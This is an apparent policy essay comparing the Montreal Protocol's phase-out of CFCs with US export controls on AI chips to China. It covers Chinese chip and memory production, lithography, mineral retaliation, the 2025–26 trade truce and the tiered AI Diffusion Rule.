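Engineers found ways to keep food cold without CFCs, and people eventually replaced their old refrigerators with CFC-free ones. Chinese companies are also replacing a product they can no longer buy freely, but a Chinese AI chip that works as well as Nvidia's gives its owner the computing power that the US government wants to deny.

### How the CFC substitutes came about

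DeSombre shows that substitutes for CFCs were not yet available when governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, although later writers often assumed that their availability had made agreement possible. DuPont developed other propellants for spray cans in the 1970s, when American consumers turned against CFCs, but around 1980 it stopped looking for substitutes for the remaining uses and did not resume until 1986.

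DeSombre concludes that the companies really had stopped researching substitutes, and were not hiding working ones to avoid regulation. Stopping made sense at the time, since few customers would pay five to ten times as much for a chemical that did the same job.

The treaty created a market for companies developing CFC substitutes, because CFC users would need alternatives. The first products appeared in 1988, and more followed in the early 1990s. AT&T's was a solvent derived from citrus fruit that could replace CFC-113 for cleaning circuit boards. Some users didn't need a new chemical, because electronics companies learned to solder boards without leaving residue that had to be cleaned off.

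The American tax helped close the price gap. Suppose a CFC with an ozone depletion potential (ODP) of 1 cost $1 a pound before tax and its substitute cost $5. In 1990, with a tax of $1.37, the CFC cost $2.37 and was still cheaper. By 1995 the tax had risen to $5.35, well above the $3.55 in the original plan. The CFC then cost $6.35, so a factory saved money by switching. The tax alone would not have made a $10 substitute cheaper than the CFC, but CFCs were also becoming scarcer as the deadline for ending production approached.

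### Replacing the replacements

Some of the new chemicals did a different kind of harm. HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners, does not damage the ozone layer but warms the climate. It was still an improvement, because CFC-12 is more than seven times as strong a greenhouse gas. But the use of HFCs kept growing as more people bought air conditioners.

The Kigali Amendment therefore requires developed countries to cut their HFC consumption to 15% of a baseline by 2036. China and most other developing countries have to reach 20% by 2045. Together the cuts could avoid up to half a degree of warming by the end of the century. Many carmakers have switched to HFO-1234yf, which breaks down in the air within weeks and has very little effect on the climate. But it leaves behind trifluoroacetic acid, a long-lasting pollutant, so this substitute may not be harmless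 either.

Carmakers have changed their refrigerant twice without giving up air conditioning. Chemists could find substitutes because the properties that let a refrigerant cool are different from the ones that damage the atmosphere.

### When the useful part is also the dangerous part

Nobody knows how to make a similar separation in an AI chip. The same arithmetic can help a drug company predict the shape of a protein and an army choose its targets, so a chip that was useless for targeting would also be of little use for predicting protein shapes.

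The closest thing to a harmless substitute might be a chip that does ordinary work but can't join a very large cluster. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described one in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). Each chip would exchange data at full speed only with a fixed set of others, such as those in the same server. A hospital could use these chips to run a model, but a developer would struggle to train a leading model on thousands of them.

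A deliberately limited American chip would help only with some dangers. A trained model that finds weaknesses in computer networks can run on a few chips, and newer training methods need less communication between groups of chips. Chinese customers would also have to prefer the limited American chip to an unlimited Chinese one.

Substitutes therefore helped the Montreal Protocol but weaken the chip controls. Foam makers brought the treaty's goal closer as they replaced CFC-11, and a full range of good substitutes allowed governments to finish phasing out CFCs. When Huawei sells a chip in place of one from Nvidia, China gets computing power that the United States can't withhold. If China had a full range of good chips of its own, the controls would deny it almost nothing.

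### Huawei's chips and SMIC's factories

Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C processors in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Their combined total processing performance (TPP) would equal that of about 456,000 H100s. Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend range.

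Huawei has also brought its later chips forward. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the Ascend 960DT, a training chip, should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of the original target. The newspaper has an interest in making Chinese progress look unstoppable, but the American analyst Jon Peddie reports the same nine-month gain in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). He adds that Huawei admitted it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

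Even so, Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' Russian report *Глава Huawei* (2026), though the company acknowledges that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect. The claim is plausible, because Nvidia's $2.4 billion in its latest quarter, from less advanced chips, would come to just under $10 billion a year, which is less than Huawei expects. But outselling Nvidia in China is easier now that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 there.

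SMIC makes most of Huawei's dies with its 7-nanometre-class process, a generation that TSMC introduced in 2018. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets far fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does on similar processes. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three months at TSMC. A long cycle slows learning because engineers have to wait longer to see whether a change worked.

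Several analysts think SMIC's limited capacity is the main obstacle. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe it as a more immediate problem than chip design. TrendForce (2025), in *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup*, questions whether SMIC's capacity would allow Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, to more than triple its output in 2026.

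But SMIC's capacity doesn't look small compared with Huawei's plans. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. About 80 dies the size of an Ascend fit on one wafer. If 40% of them worked, 1.6 million good dies would take about 50,000 wafers, or less than a month of the forecast capacity. The forecast may be too high, and SMIC also has to make phone processors and serve Huawei's competitors. Still, the calculation suggests that SMIC's capacity isn't Huawei's only constraint.

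### The memory shortage

Epoch AI thinks high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the bottleneck in Huawei's production of AI chips. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With Chinese-made memory alone, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is trying to fill the gap. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (October 2026) described its plan to start limited production of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, by the end of the year. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. If both companies spent the same on each stack they made, a working stack would cost CXMT 2.8 times as much as it costs SK Hynix, assuming a 25% yield at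 CXMT.

CXMT's memory also performs more like the previous generation, HBM3, according to one of Reuters' anonymous sources. Samsung now sells HBM4.

In an open market, few customers would buy memory that cost more and performed worse. Chinese chip designers want it because the United States restricted exports of HBM in December 2024, and smuggled memory can cost several times the normal price. The shortage has already contributed to price rises of 20% to 50% for AI chips from Huawei and three other Chinese companies. It also gives CXMT customers while the company learns to raise its yield, which it can do only by making a lot of memory.

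Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease by 2030 as Chinese production grows. The main limit would then be the speed of Huawei's chips, which Epoch AI expects to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them.

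### Chinese lithography machines

Chinese factories print their most advanced chips with immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which sharpen the pattern by placing water between the lens and the wafer. A single exposure can print 28-nanometre-class features, and repeated exposures can reach 7 nanometres. Until 2026 nearly all of these machines came from ASML.

Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China began producing its own immersion DUV lithography machines in July 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) summarises a report by *The Information* that the first machines would go to SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong that year. A month before production began, the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, had predicted commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s.

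The news did not quite disprove that forecast, because a first delivery is not commercial scale. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, gives planned output as five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML. At that rate, China would need about 60 years to replace the roughly 300 DUV machines already running in its factories. Nobody outside the programme knows how reliably the new machines work.

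China is much further from making its own EUV machines. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, presented a prototype 15-watt light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts mass production three to five years away. The sources in ASML's current machines produce about 500 watts, so a machine using the prototype would take more than 30 times as long to expose each wafer. It would also need mirrors and a stage that moves the wafer with extreme precision.

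| | China | Leading foreign company |
|---|---|---|
| Share of HBM3E chips that work | 20–30% (CXMT) | About 70% (SK Hynix) |
| Time to make an AI chip | About 8 months (SMIC) | About 3 months (TSMC) |
| Immersion DUV machines a year | 5 planned | 130 (ASML) |
| Power of EUV light source | 15 watts, prototype (Langdao Silex) | About 500 watts, in use (ASML) |

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a practical EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points out that state-funded projects also need to show results. Both explanations are plausible, but the quick start of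 DUV production is a reason to be cautious about any ten-year forecast.

### Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips

The Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. The United States blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Within weeks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid it, especially for government work. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China.

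Chinese officials treated the much faster H200 less consistently. In January 2026, as Washington opened the way for sales, the press reported that Chinese customs officers had told agents the chip was not permitted. Later that month, the press reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies. But the sales did not last. "In China, we have now dropped to zero," Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, according to Tom's Hardware.

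Beijing is giving up computing power that its companies want now in return for an industry that Washington can't cut off later. Rich countries did something similar when they taxed and then banned CFCs, making an established product harder to buy so that customers would pay for its replacement. Given this policy, lifting the American controls might not restore Nvidia's old market. Chinese officials saw the United States stop and restart H20 sales within three months, and they have good reason to expect that sales could be stopped again.

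### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and published detailed targets in its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that replacing foreign chipmaking tools was official policy before the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018. Defenders of the controls can also point to solar panels and electric cars, two industries China came to dominate even though no foreign government had blocked sales of those products to it.

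But a target didn't guarantee customers, because before the controls Alibaba and Tencent could buy the best chips in the world and had little reason to help a local supplier through its early failures. Another report from the same think tank, CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, argues that the restrictions made the effort more urgent and unified. Government money followed, and in 2024 the third round of the national fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two rounds together.

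SMIC's accounts are limited evidence for this view, because they show that the company is doing well but not how many AI processors it can make. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 36% higher than a year earlier and its profit nearly three times as high, and describes its AI market as captive. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion, with 90.8% of it from China. But the AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive credited for the strong quarter were mostly supporting parts, such as power-management and controller chips.

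The most convincing attempt to measure the effect of export controls directly concerns an older rule. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. Officials first listed 77 types of product, then removed 18 after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues used those 18 as a comparison group in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*. Chinese firms that relied on the goods still on the list imported far less of them, while their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3%. The two groups weren't identical, because the reviewers considered military relevance and the American share of exports when they removed products, but the comparison is much better than looking only at firms before and after the rule.

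Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that Chinese companies on the Entity List did not raise their research spending, either in total or relative to their size. They matched these companies with similar unlisted ones, using data from 2015 to 2022.

Both results may be right. A company on the Entity List loses foreign technology that it may need for its own research, while the suppliers that gain its orders may not be on the list. Someone who studied only Huawei could miss the new research at CXMT. Neither study covers much of the period since October 2022, and a manufacturer can probably replace an ordinary industrial product more easily than an EUV machine.

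Simple patent counts add little evidence. Tom's Hardware's *China semiconductor patent applications skyrocket amid US export restrictions* reports that Chinese filings rose 42% in 2023–24, but filings rose 22% worldwide during the same AI boom, and a count gives trivial inventions the same weight as important ones.

Critics also argue that the controls weaken the American companies that China is trying to catch. *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that found affected American firms lost $130 billion in market value. But CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries and found no substantial evidence of harm to their innovation. Investors may have valued the companies lower because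 of lost Chinese sales, while strong demand elsewhere kept paying for research.

Much of the argument depends on whether Chinese chipmakers lack customers or the means to produce. If they lacked customers, American sales to China would take orders from Huawei and slow its progress. At present they lack memory and good chipmaking machines, so Huawei could still sell every Ascend it made if China received an extra shipment of H200s. The shipment would therefore mostly add to China's computing power. It might also lower the prices Huawei can charge, leaving it less money to expand, but that effect would be slower.

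For now this favours the controls, particularly those on tools and memory, which directly limit production. The case for selling chips to China would be stronger if CXMT's yields approached SK Hynix's and Chinese factories could make more AI chips than their customers wanted. Huawei would then have to compete for buyers, and keeping Nvidia out of China would protect Huawei much more than it does now.

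## Can the restricted country retaliate?

China will need years to build its own chip industry, but it can retaliate much sooner by restricting minerals that American and allied factories need. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol had nothing comparable to withhold.

### Why outsiders had little leverage over the treaty

The American negotiator Robert Reinstein recalls in the oral history published by ADST that industrialised countries accounted for 90% of CFC consumption and almost all production in 1987. The countries most likely to stay out needed the members as customers. Reinstein had South Korea particularly in mind. The substitutes for CFCs cost more and at first worked slightly less well, so a Korean company that kept using CFCs could have sold refrigerators more cheaply than its American competitors. The trade ban threatened to close the American market to those refrigerators.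 South Korea could have restricted American goods in return, but it had less to lose by joining the treaty. Large developing countries had more leverage because their future use of CFCs could cancel out everyone else's cuts, and they used that leverage to bargain over the terms of joining.

World trade law gave countries outside the Montreal Protocol little help. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) normally forbids one member to ban trade with another, and a country harmed by an illegal ban can ask for permission to retaliate. Article XX allows exceptions, including for protecting health and conserving natural resources, but a government using them may not discriminate unfairly between countries in the same situation. Reinstein says this is why the protocol exempted non-members that took equivalent action. Only Colombia, which had restricted CFCs to some degree without ratifying,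 ever received the exemption. No trade tribunal ruled on the protocol's ban on trade with non-members, since members never had to impose it.

The chip controls would be hard to justify under Article XX. Its exception for natural resources requires a government to restrict production or consumption at home as well. China defended its quotas on rare-earth exports as conservation, but they favoured its own manufacturers, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them in 2014. The United States does not limit its own companies' use of AI chips, so it relies on a separate exception for national security. When China complained to the WTO about the chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that the organisation could not judge questions of national security. The WTO's appeals body has not had enough judges to hear cases since 2019, so China could not expect a binding ruling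 soon even if it had a good case. China has retaliated without a ruling, and it also cites national security for its mineral controls.

### Where the minerals enter chipmaking

The shares below are approximate and describe the market in 2023 and 2024, when China's restrictions began to affect it.

| Material | China's share of world supply | Use in chips and chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | About 99% of primary production | Radio and power chips, lasers that carry data between servers |
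| Germanium | About 60% of refined metal | Silicon-germanium layers in transistors, optical fibre |
| Yttrium | More than 90% of refining | Protective coatings inside etching machines |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Nearly all refining | Magnets that keep their strength when hot, for motors |

Yttrium, dysprosium and terbium are rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter article, puts China's share of all rare-earth refining above 90%. Most rare earths are not especially scarce, but they occur mixed together and are so chemically similar that separating them takes hundreds of steps and produces a lot of waste. China was willing to do this cheaply.

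An AI chip is mostly silicon and copper, so a shortage of rare earths would affect Nvidia mainly through its suppliers. Chipmakers cut circuit patterns into silicon with a plasma that contains fluorine, and the plasma also attacks the walls of the machine. A coating of yttrium oxide, a rare-earth compound, protects the walls, but it wears away, so factories have to replace the coated parts. Lithography machines also use strong rare-earth magnets to move the wafer quickly and position it precisely.

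### China's restrictions, step by step

Several of China's measures closely followed American ones.

| Date | American measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2023 | Controls of October 2022 in force, with Japanese and Dutch tool controls following | Licences for gallium and germanium exports |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more tools | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States, one day later |
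| April 2025 | Tariffs on most imports | Licences for seven rare earths, two days later |
| September–October 2025 | Rule on affiliates of listed companies | Controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign-made goods |
| November 2025 | Affiliates rule suspended for a year | October rules and December 2024 ban suspended for a year |

Chinese customs recorded no exports of gallium or germanium in August 2023, the first month of licensing. Exports resumed as officials granted licences, but buyers could no longer count on supply. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that the price of germanium had risen from just over $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 to nearly $5,000.

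The December 2024 ban also prohibited companies in other countries from passing the Chinese minerals on to American buyers. China had trouble enforcing this, much as the United States has trouble with smuggled chips. Reuters found that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico in the five months after the ban roughly equalled the total for the previous three years.

Losing Chinese gallium and germanium did only minor harm to the American economy. In a 2024 report, the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on both would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. A few companies could still be in serious trouble, but a loss of this size would not force Washington to change its chip policy.

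The rare-earth licences of April 2025 had a much larger effect. China's exports of rare-earth magnets in May were 74% lower than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets, and Suzuki stopped making one of its car models in Japan. Yttrium became so scarce outside China that buyers there could hardly get it. By November 2025 yttrium oxide cost about $270 a kilogram in Europe, up from about $6 in January, while the Chinese price stayed near $7.

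China's rules of October 2025 went further and, copying American law, covered goods made in other countries. A magnet made in Germany would have needed a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese material made up as little as 0.1% of its value. Chinese officials would also have reviewed, case by case, any rare earths meant for making advanced logic or memory chips, or the tools used to make those chips. This would have given Beijing some control over TSMC's and ASML's supplies.

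### The affiliates rule

Before China's October measures, the United States issued the affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). The list had not automatically covered subsidiaries, so a listed company could buy through one that officials had not yet named. The rule combines the stakes of all listed owners, so it would cover a factory owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another.

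The rule affected advanced AI chips less than ordinary tools, parts and materials, because since 2023 selling those chips to a company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence anyway. The rule covered a great many companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security expected that suspending it for a year would reduce licence applications by only 245. That figure probably understates the rule's effect, because many sellers would drop a customer rather than apply for a licence they expected officials to refuse.

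A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, then showed that China had other goods to withhold. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on the Entity List, so the new rule would have covered Nexperia too. The Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company on 30 September 2025, citing poor management and the risk of losing its technology. Days later China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged about 70% of its products. Honda soon had to cut production in North America. The missing chips were cheap, but carmakers cannot finish a car without them and need months to approve a replacement.

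### How the controls became bargaining material

American officials began to trade chip controls for minerals before the truce. In late May 2025 the United States told the main suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences. Later that month Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 chip was part of the agreement over magnets.

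The truce that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in South Korea on 30 October 2025 made the exchange more formal. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and cut some tariffs. China suspended its October rules and, soon afterwards, the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. It kept the April 2025 licence requirement for seven rare earths, the measure that had done the most damage.

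The affiliates rule was about six weeks old when it was suspended. The truce left the much older controls on EUV machines and the best AI chips in place, so China's retaliation stopped a new measure without reversing the main policy. The deal also covered tariffs, so nobody outside the talks can tell how much the minerals alone influenced the outcome.

Even so, suspending a rule in return for magnets weakens Washington's claim that the controls are purely a matter of security. It also gives Beijing a good reason to restrict magnets again when it dislikes the next rule, and the Dutch government another reason to resist limits on ASML's sales. No government could have bargained with the Montreal Protocol's limits like this, because a single member could not suspend them.

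### What happened when the suspensions ran out

The affiliates rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027.

AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, says China's commerce ministry announced on 9 November that it would also extend the pause on its October 2025 rules to the same date. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) adds that the ministry suspended for two more months a ban on 16 American organisations buying Chinese goods with military uses.

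The suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban had a separate deadline of 27 November. Three days earlier, China extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the same 2024 notice also bans exports of goods with military uses to the American armed forces and their suppliers, and that this ban remains in force.

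Nothing expired in November, but both governments replaced a one-year arrangement with one lasting about two months. A company that needs dysprosium or germanium can hardly plan a factory around such a short arrangement. The uncertainty gives it a reason to stockpile or look for another supplier, even while the Chinese bans are inactive.

### Beijing's answer to the November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department announced its remote-access rule on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen. *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response.

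China's first response was verbal. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that on Tuesday a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, described the rule as economic coercion and promised "necessary steps" to protect Chinese interests. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going ahead, but also asked for talks. The ministry also complained that the rule breaks agreements between the two presidents, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026).

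The United States went ahead with the rule, which took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. China's published account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the truce. Five days later, China's commerce ministry renewed the suspension of its gallium ban, although letting the ban return would have been an easy way to retaliate.

Beijing may have had less visible ways to apply pressure. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), also a Reuters report, says rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that the Chinese "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once". Slow licensing lets China hold back supplies without announcing a countermeasure, then speed up deliveries when Washington offers a concession.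 It also makes retaliation hard for outsiders to measure, because a late licence may only reflect a backlog of applications.

### A veto on new controls?

These events can be read as giving China a standing veto over tighter controls. The best evidence is the affiliates rule. Washington adopted the rule, China threatened supplies that carmakers and chipmakers could not replace, and more than a year later the rule is still not in force. Officials considering another broad measure now have to ask how it might harm American factories.

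The November rule suggests that China does not have an absolute veto, since it took effect in the week of a summit despite an explicit threat. But the rule may not have fully tested China's resolve. Existing data centres have a grace period until February 2027, so Beijing can wait to see how strictly officials apply the rule. Beijing also had its own reasons to keep the summit friendly. China's leverage therefore seems strong enough to stop some broad measures, particularly those that would cut off many Chinese companies, but not every new restriction on chips.

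The other view is that retaliation loses force as buyers find new sources. This is most convincing for gallium. Alumina refineries can extract it from the liquid they already use to process bauxite, and several countries did so until cheap Chinese supply drove them out of the market. The United States uses only about 20 tonnes a year. Alcoa has planned a plant in Western Australia that would make about 100 tonnes a year, and the Greek company Metlen aims to make 50 tonnes a year by 2028. Either would cover American needs if its owners finished it and sold enough of the output to American buyers.

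Stockpiling gallium would help sooner. Even at $2,000 a kilogram, a year's supply for the United States would cost about $40 million and fit in one lorry. Unlike a stock of AI chips, it would also keep its value, because the metal will be just as useful in ten years.

The small market is also why private companies had not already solved the problem. If Beijing relaxed its controls, a new plant might have to compete with Chinese gallium at a fraction of today's price. Rare-earth prices soared after China restricted exports in 2010, then collapsed, and the American producer Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. To prevent a repeat, the US Defense Department agreed in 2025 to guarantee the mining company MP Materials a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals.

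Rare earths will take longer to replace than gallium. Japan started looking for other suppliers after the 2010 restrictions and helped finance Lynas, an Australian miner. Japan's dependence on China fell from about 90% to about 60%, but this took roughly a decade. Lynas produced its first separated dysprosium only in May 2025. Replacing Chinese supply requires a separation plant, trained chemists and a magnet factory as well as a mine.

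America's allies are also vulnerable to retaliation. Nurmamat (2026), in *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*, reports that the shipments restarted in mid-2026. Japan makes many of the tools and materials that chip factories need, so China can put pressure on the American coalition without restricting exports to the United States.

The two readings mostly describe different periods. For the next few years, China can respond to a broad new control with costly restrictions of its own, especially on heavy rare earths and magnets. Its position should weaken after that if governments keep funding alternative sources even when minerals are plentiful and cheap, which they failed to do after 2011. China's mineral restrictions encourage other countries to build their own supply, just as American chip restrictions encourage China to build its own. Chips are much harder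 to make than gallium, so the American advantage will probably last longer.

A government that expects its leverage to fade has a reason to use it early. If Congress passes the MATCH Act with the defence bill, allies would have to decide whether to restrict chipmaking tools across China while Beijing still has strong control over magnet supplies. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Reuters expects Trump and Xi to discuss an extension at the Group of 20 meeting in Miami in December.

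## What do other countries get for cooperating?

Developing countries agreed to give up ozone-depleting chemicals in return for extra time, money and technology. The chip controls also depend on countries with little to gain from them. Malaysia, for example, has to look for smuggled servers, and its data centres could lose Chinese tenants. The United States has mainly offered such countries permission to buy American chips.

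### The bargain in the ozone treaty

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gave a developing country ten extra years to meet the limits if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. Americans used more than a kilogram each in 1986. During the delay, these countries could increase their use as long as it stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person.

For large countries this was a generous allowance. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people, so they could have used 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the world used in 1986. DeSombre cites an estimate that the two would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008.

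The delay alone persuaded few governments. Among developing countries that were major CFC users, only Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela had joined before the London meeting of 1990. The trade ban put pressure on countries that had to import the chemicals, but China and India had their own factories. DeSombre points out that these two could have supplied a group of countries outside the treaty.

China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol until the parties agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. Governments budgeted $160 million for its first three years and promised another $80 million if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The London terms also let a developing country notify the secretariat if it cannot meet a limit for lack of funds or technology. The other members may not then begin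 compliance proceedings against it until they have considered its case.

Developed and developing countries share control of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. Its executive committee has seven members from each group, and any vote needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. DeSombre says this rule reassured each group that the other could not take over.

The fund pays only the agreed extra cost of switching. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $800,000 of new equipment to make foam without CFC-11, and its materials cost $100,000 more at first. If the equipment also saves $50,000 in maintenance, the extra cost is $850,000. The fund does not pay for the share of a factory that belongs to a company from a rich country. If a German firm owned 40% of this factory, the grant would be $510,000.

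In 1999 the committee did this on a larger scale, agreeing to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. The yearly instalments depended on audits of production. China stopped making CFCs for most uses in July 2007, two and a half years ahead of the treaty's deadline. But the audits covered only known factories, and within a decade illegal ones were making CFC-11.

By the mid-2020s the fund had approved more than $4 billion in projects, and governments had given it a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Even if the United States had paid the full $4 billion, it would have spent about a thousandth of the $3.6 trillion that American officials expected the country to gain from the treaty.

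### What the delay cost

Some countries benefited from making more of the chemicals during the extra ten years. The first limit on developing countries took effect in July 1999 and froze each country's CFC consumption at its average for 1995 to 1997. A country that expanded in those years got a higher limit and could expect the fund to pay for closing the new capacity later. Legal production in these countries also supplied smugglers.

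DeSombre writes that China applied in 1996 for money to convert one halon plant while building others. The treaty allowed the new plants, but the committee refused to pay. It also ruled out grants for any plant built after August 1995, and required countries to show that a grant would reduce their total consumption. By 1999 China still made 90% of the world's halons. Countries that increased production also gained bargaining power, and Malaysia said in 1999 that it would have to delay its phase-out unless the fund received more money.

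DeSombre thinks the Montreal Protocol would not have been politically possible without later deadlines for poorer members. Their extra time to phase out CFCs ended in 2010.

### Three tiers of access to chips

The closest American equivalent was the January 2025 scheme for licensing chips worldwide, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced AI could help hostile groups develop weapons, but also expected large economic and social benefits if approved users ran it securely. The rule divided the world outside the United States into three tiers:

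| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Singapore | A national cap, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
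| Third | Macau and arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial |

Officials would normally approve licences for a second-tier country until its total reached the national cap, about 50,000 H100s, and refuse further applications after that. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that a government could raise its cap by up to 100% by giving Washington security assurances. A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

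The Montreal Protocol's test used a per-person measure, but the basic chip cap was the same for every country, so it would have allowed India one H100 for every 29,000 people and Malta one for every 11 people.

Companies could exceed the national caps by obtaining an authorisation tied to security standards. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) describes two kinds. The universal kind was for companies from the United States and first-tier countries. An American cloud company with this authorisation and a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in second-tier countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them, so it could install more chips in Malaysia than Malaysia's own cap allowed.

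The national kind was for companies from the second tier, such as G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. To qualify, a company had to protect its data centres against theft and hacking and promise not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance. An approved company could have acquired the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027, and these chips would not have counted towards that country's cap.

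The rule rewarded cooperation by letting second-tier governments and companies get more chips if they accepted American conditions, an opportunity that China did not have. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that, besides serving security, the rule was meant to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could offer an alternative.
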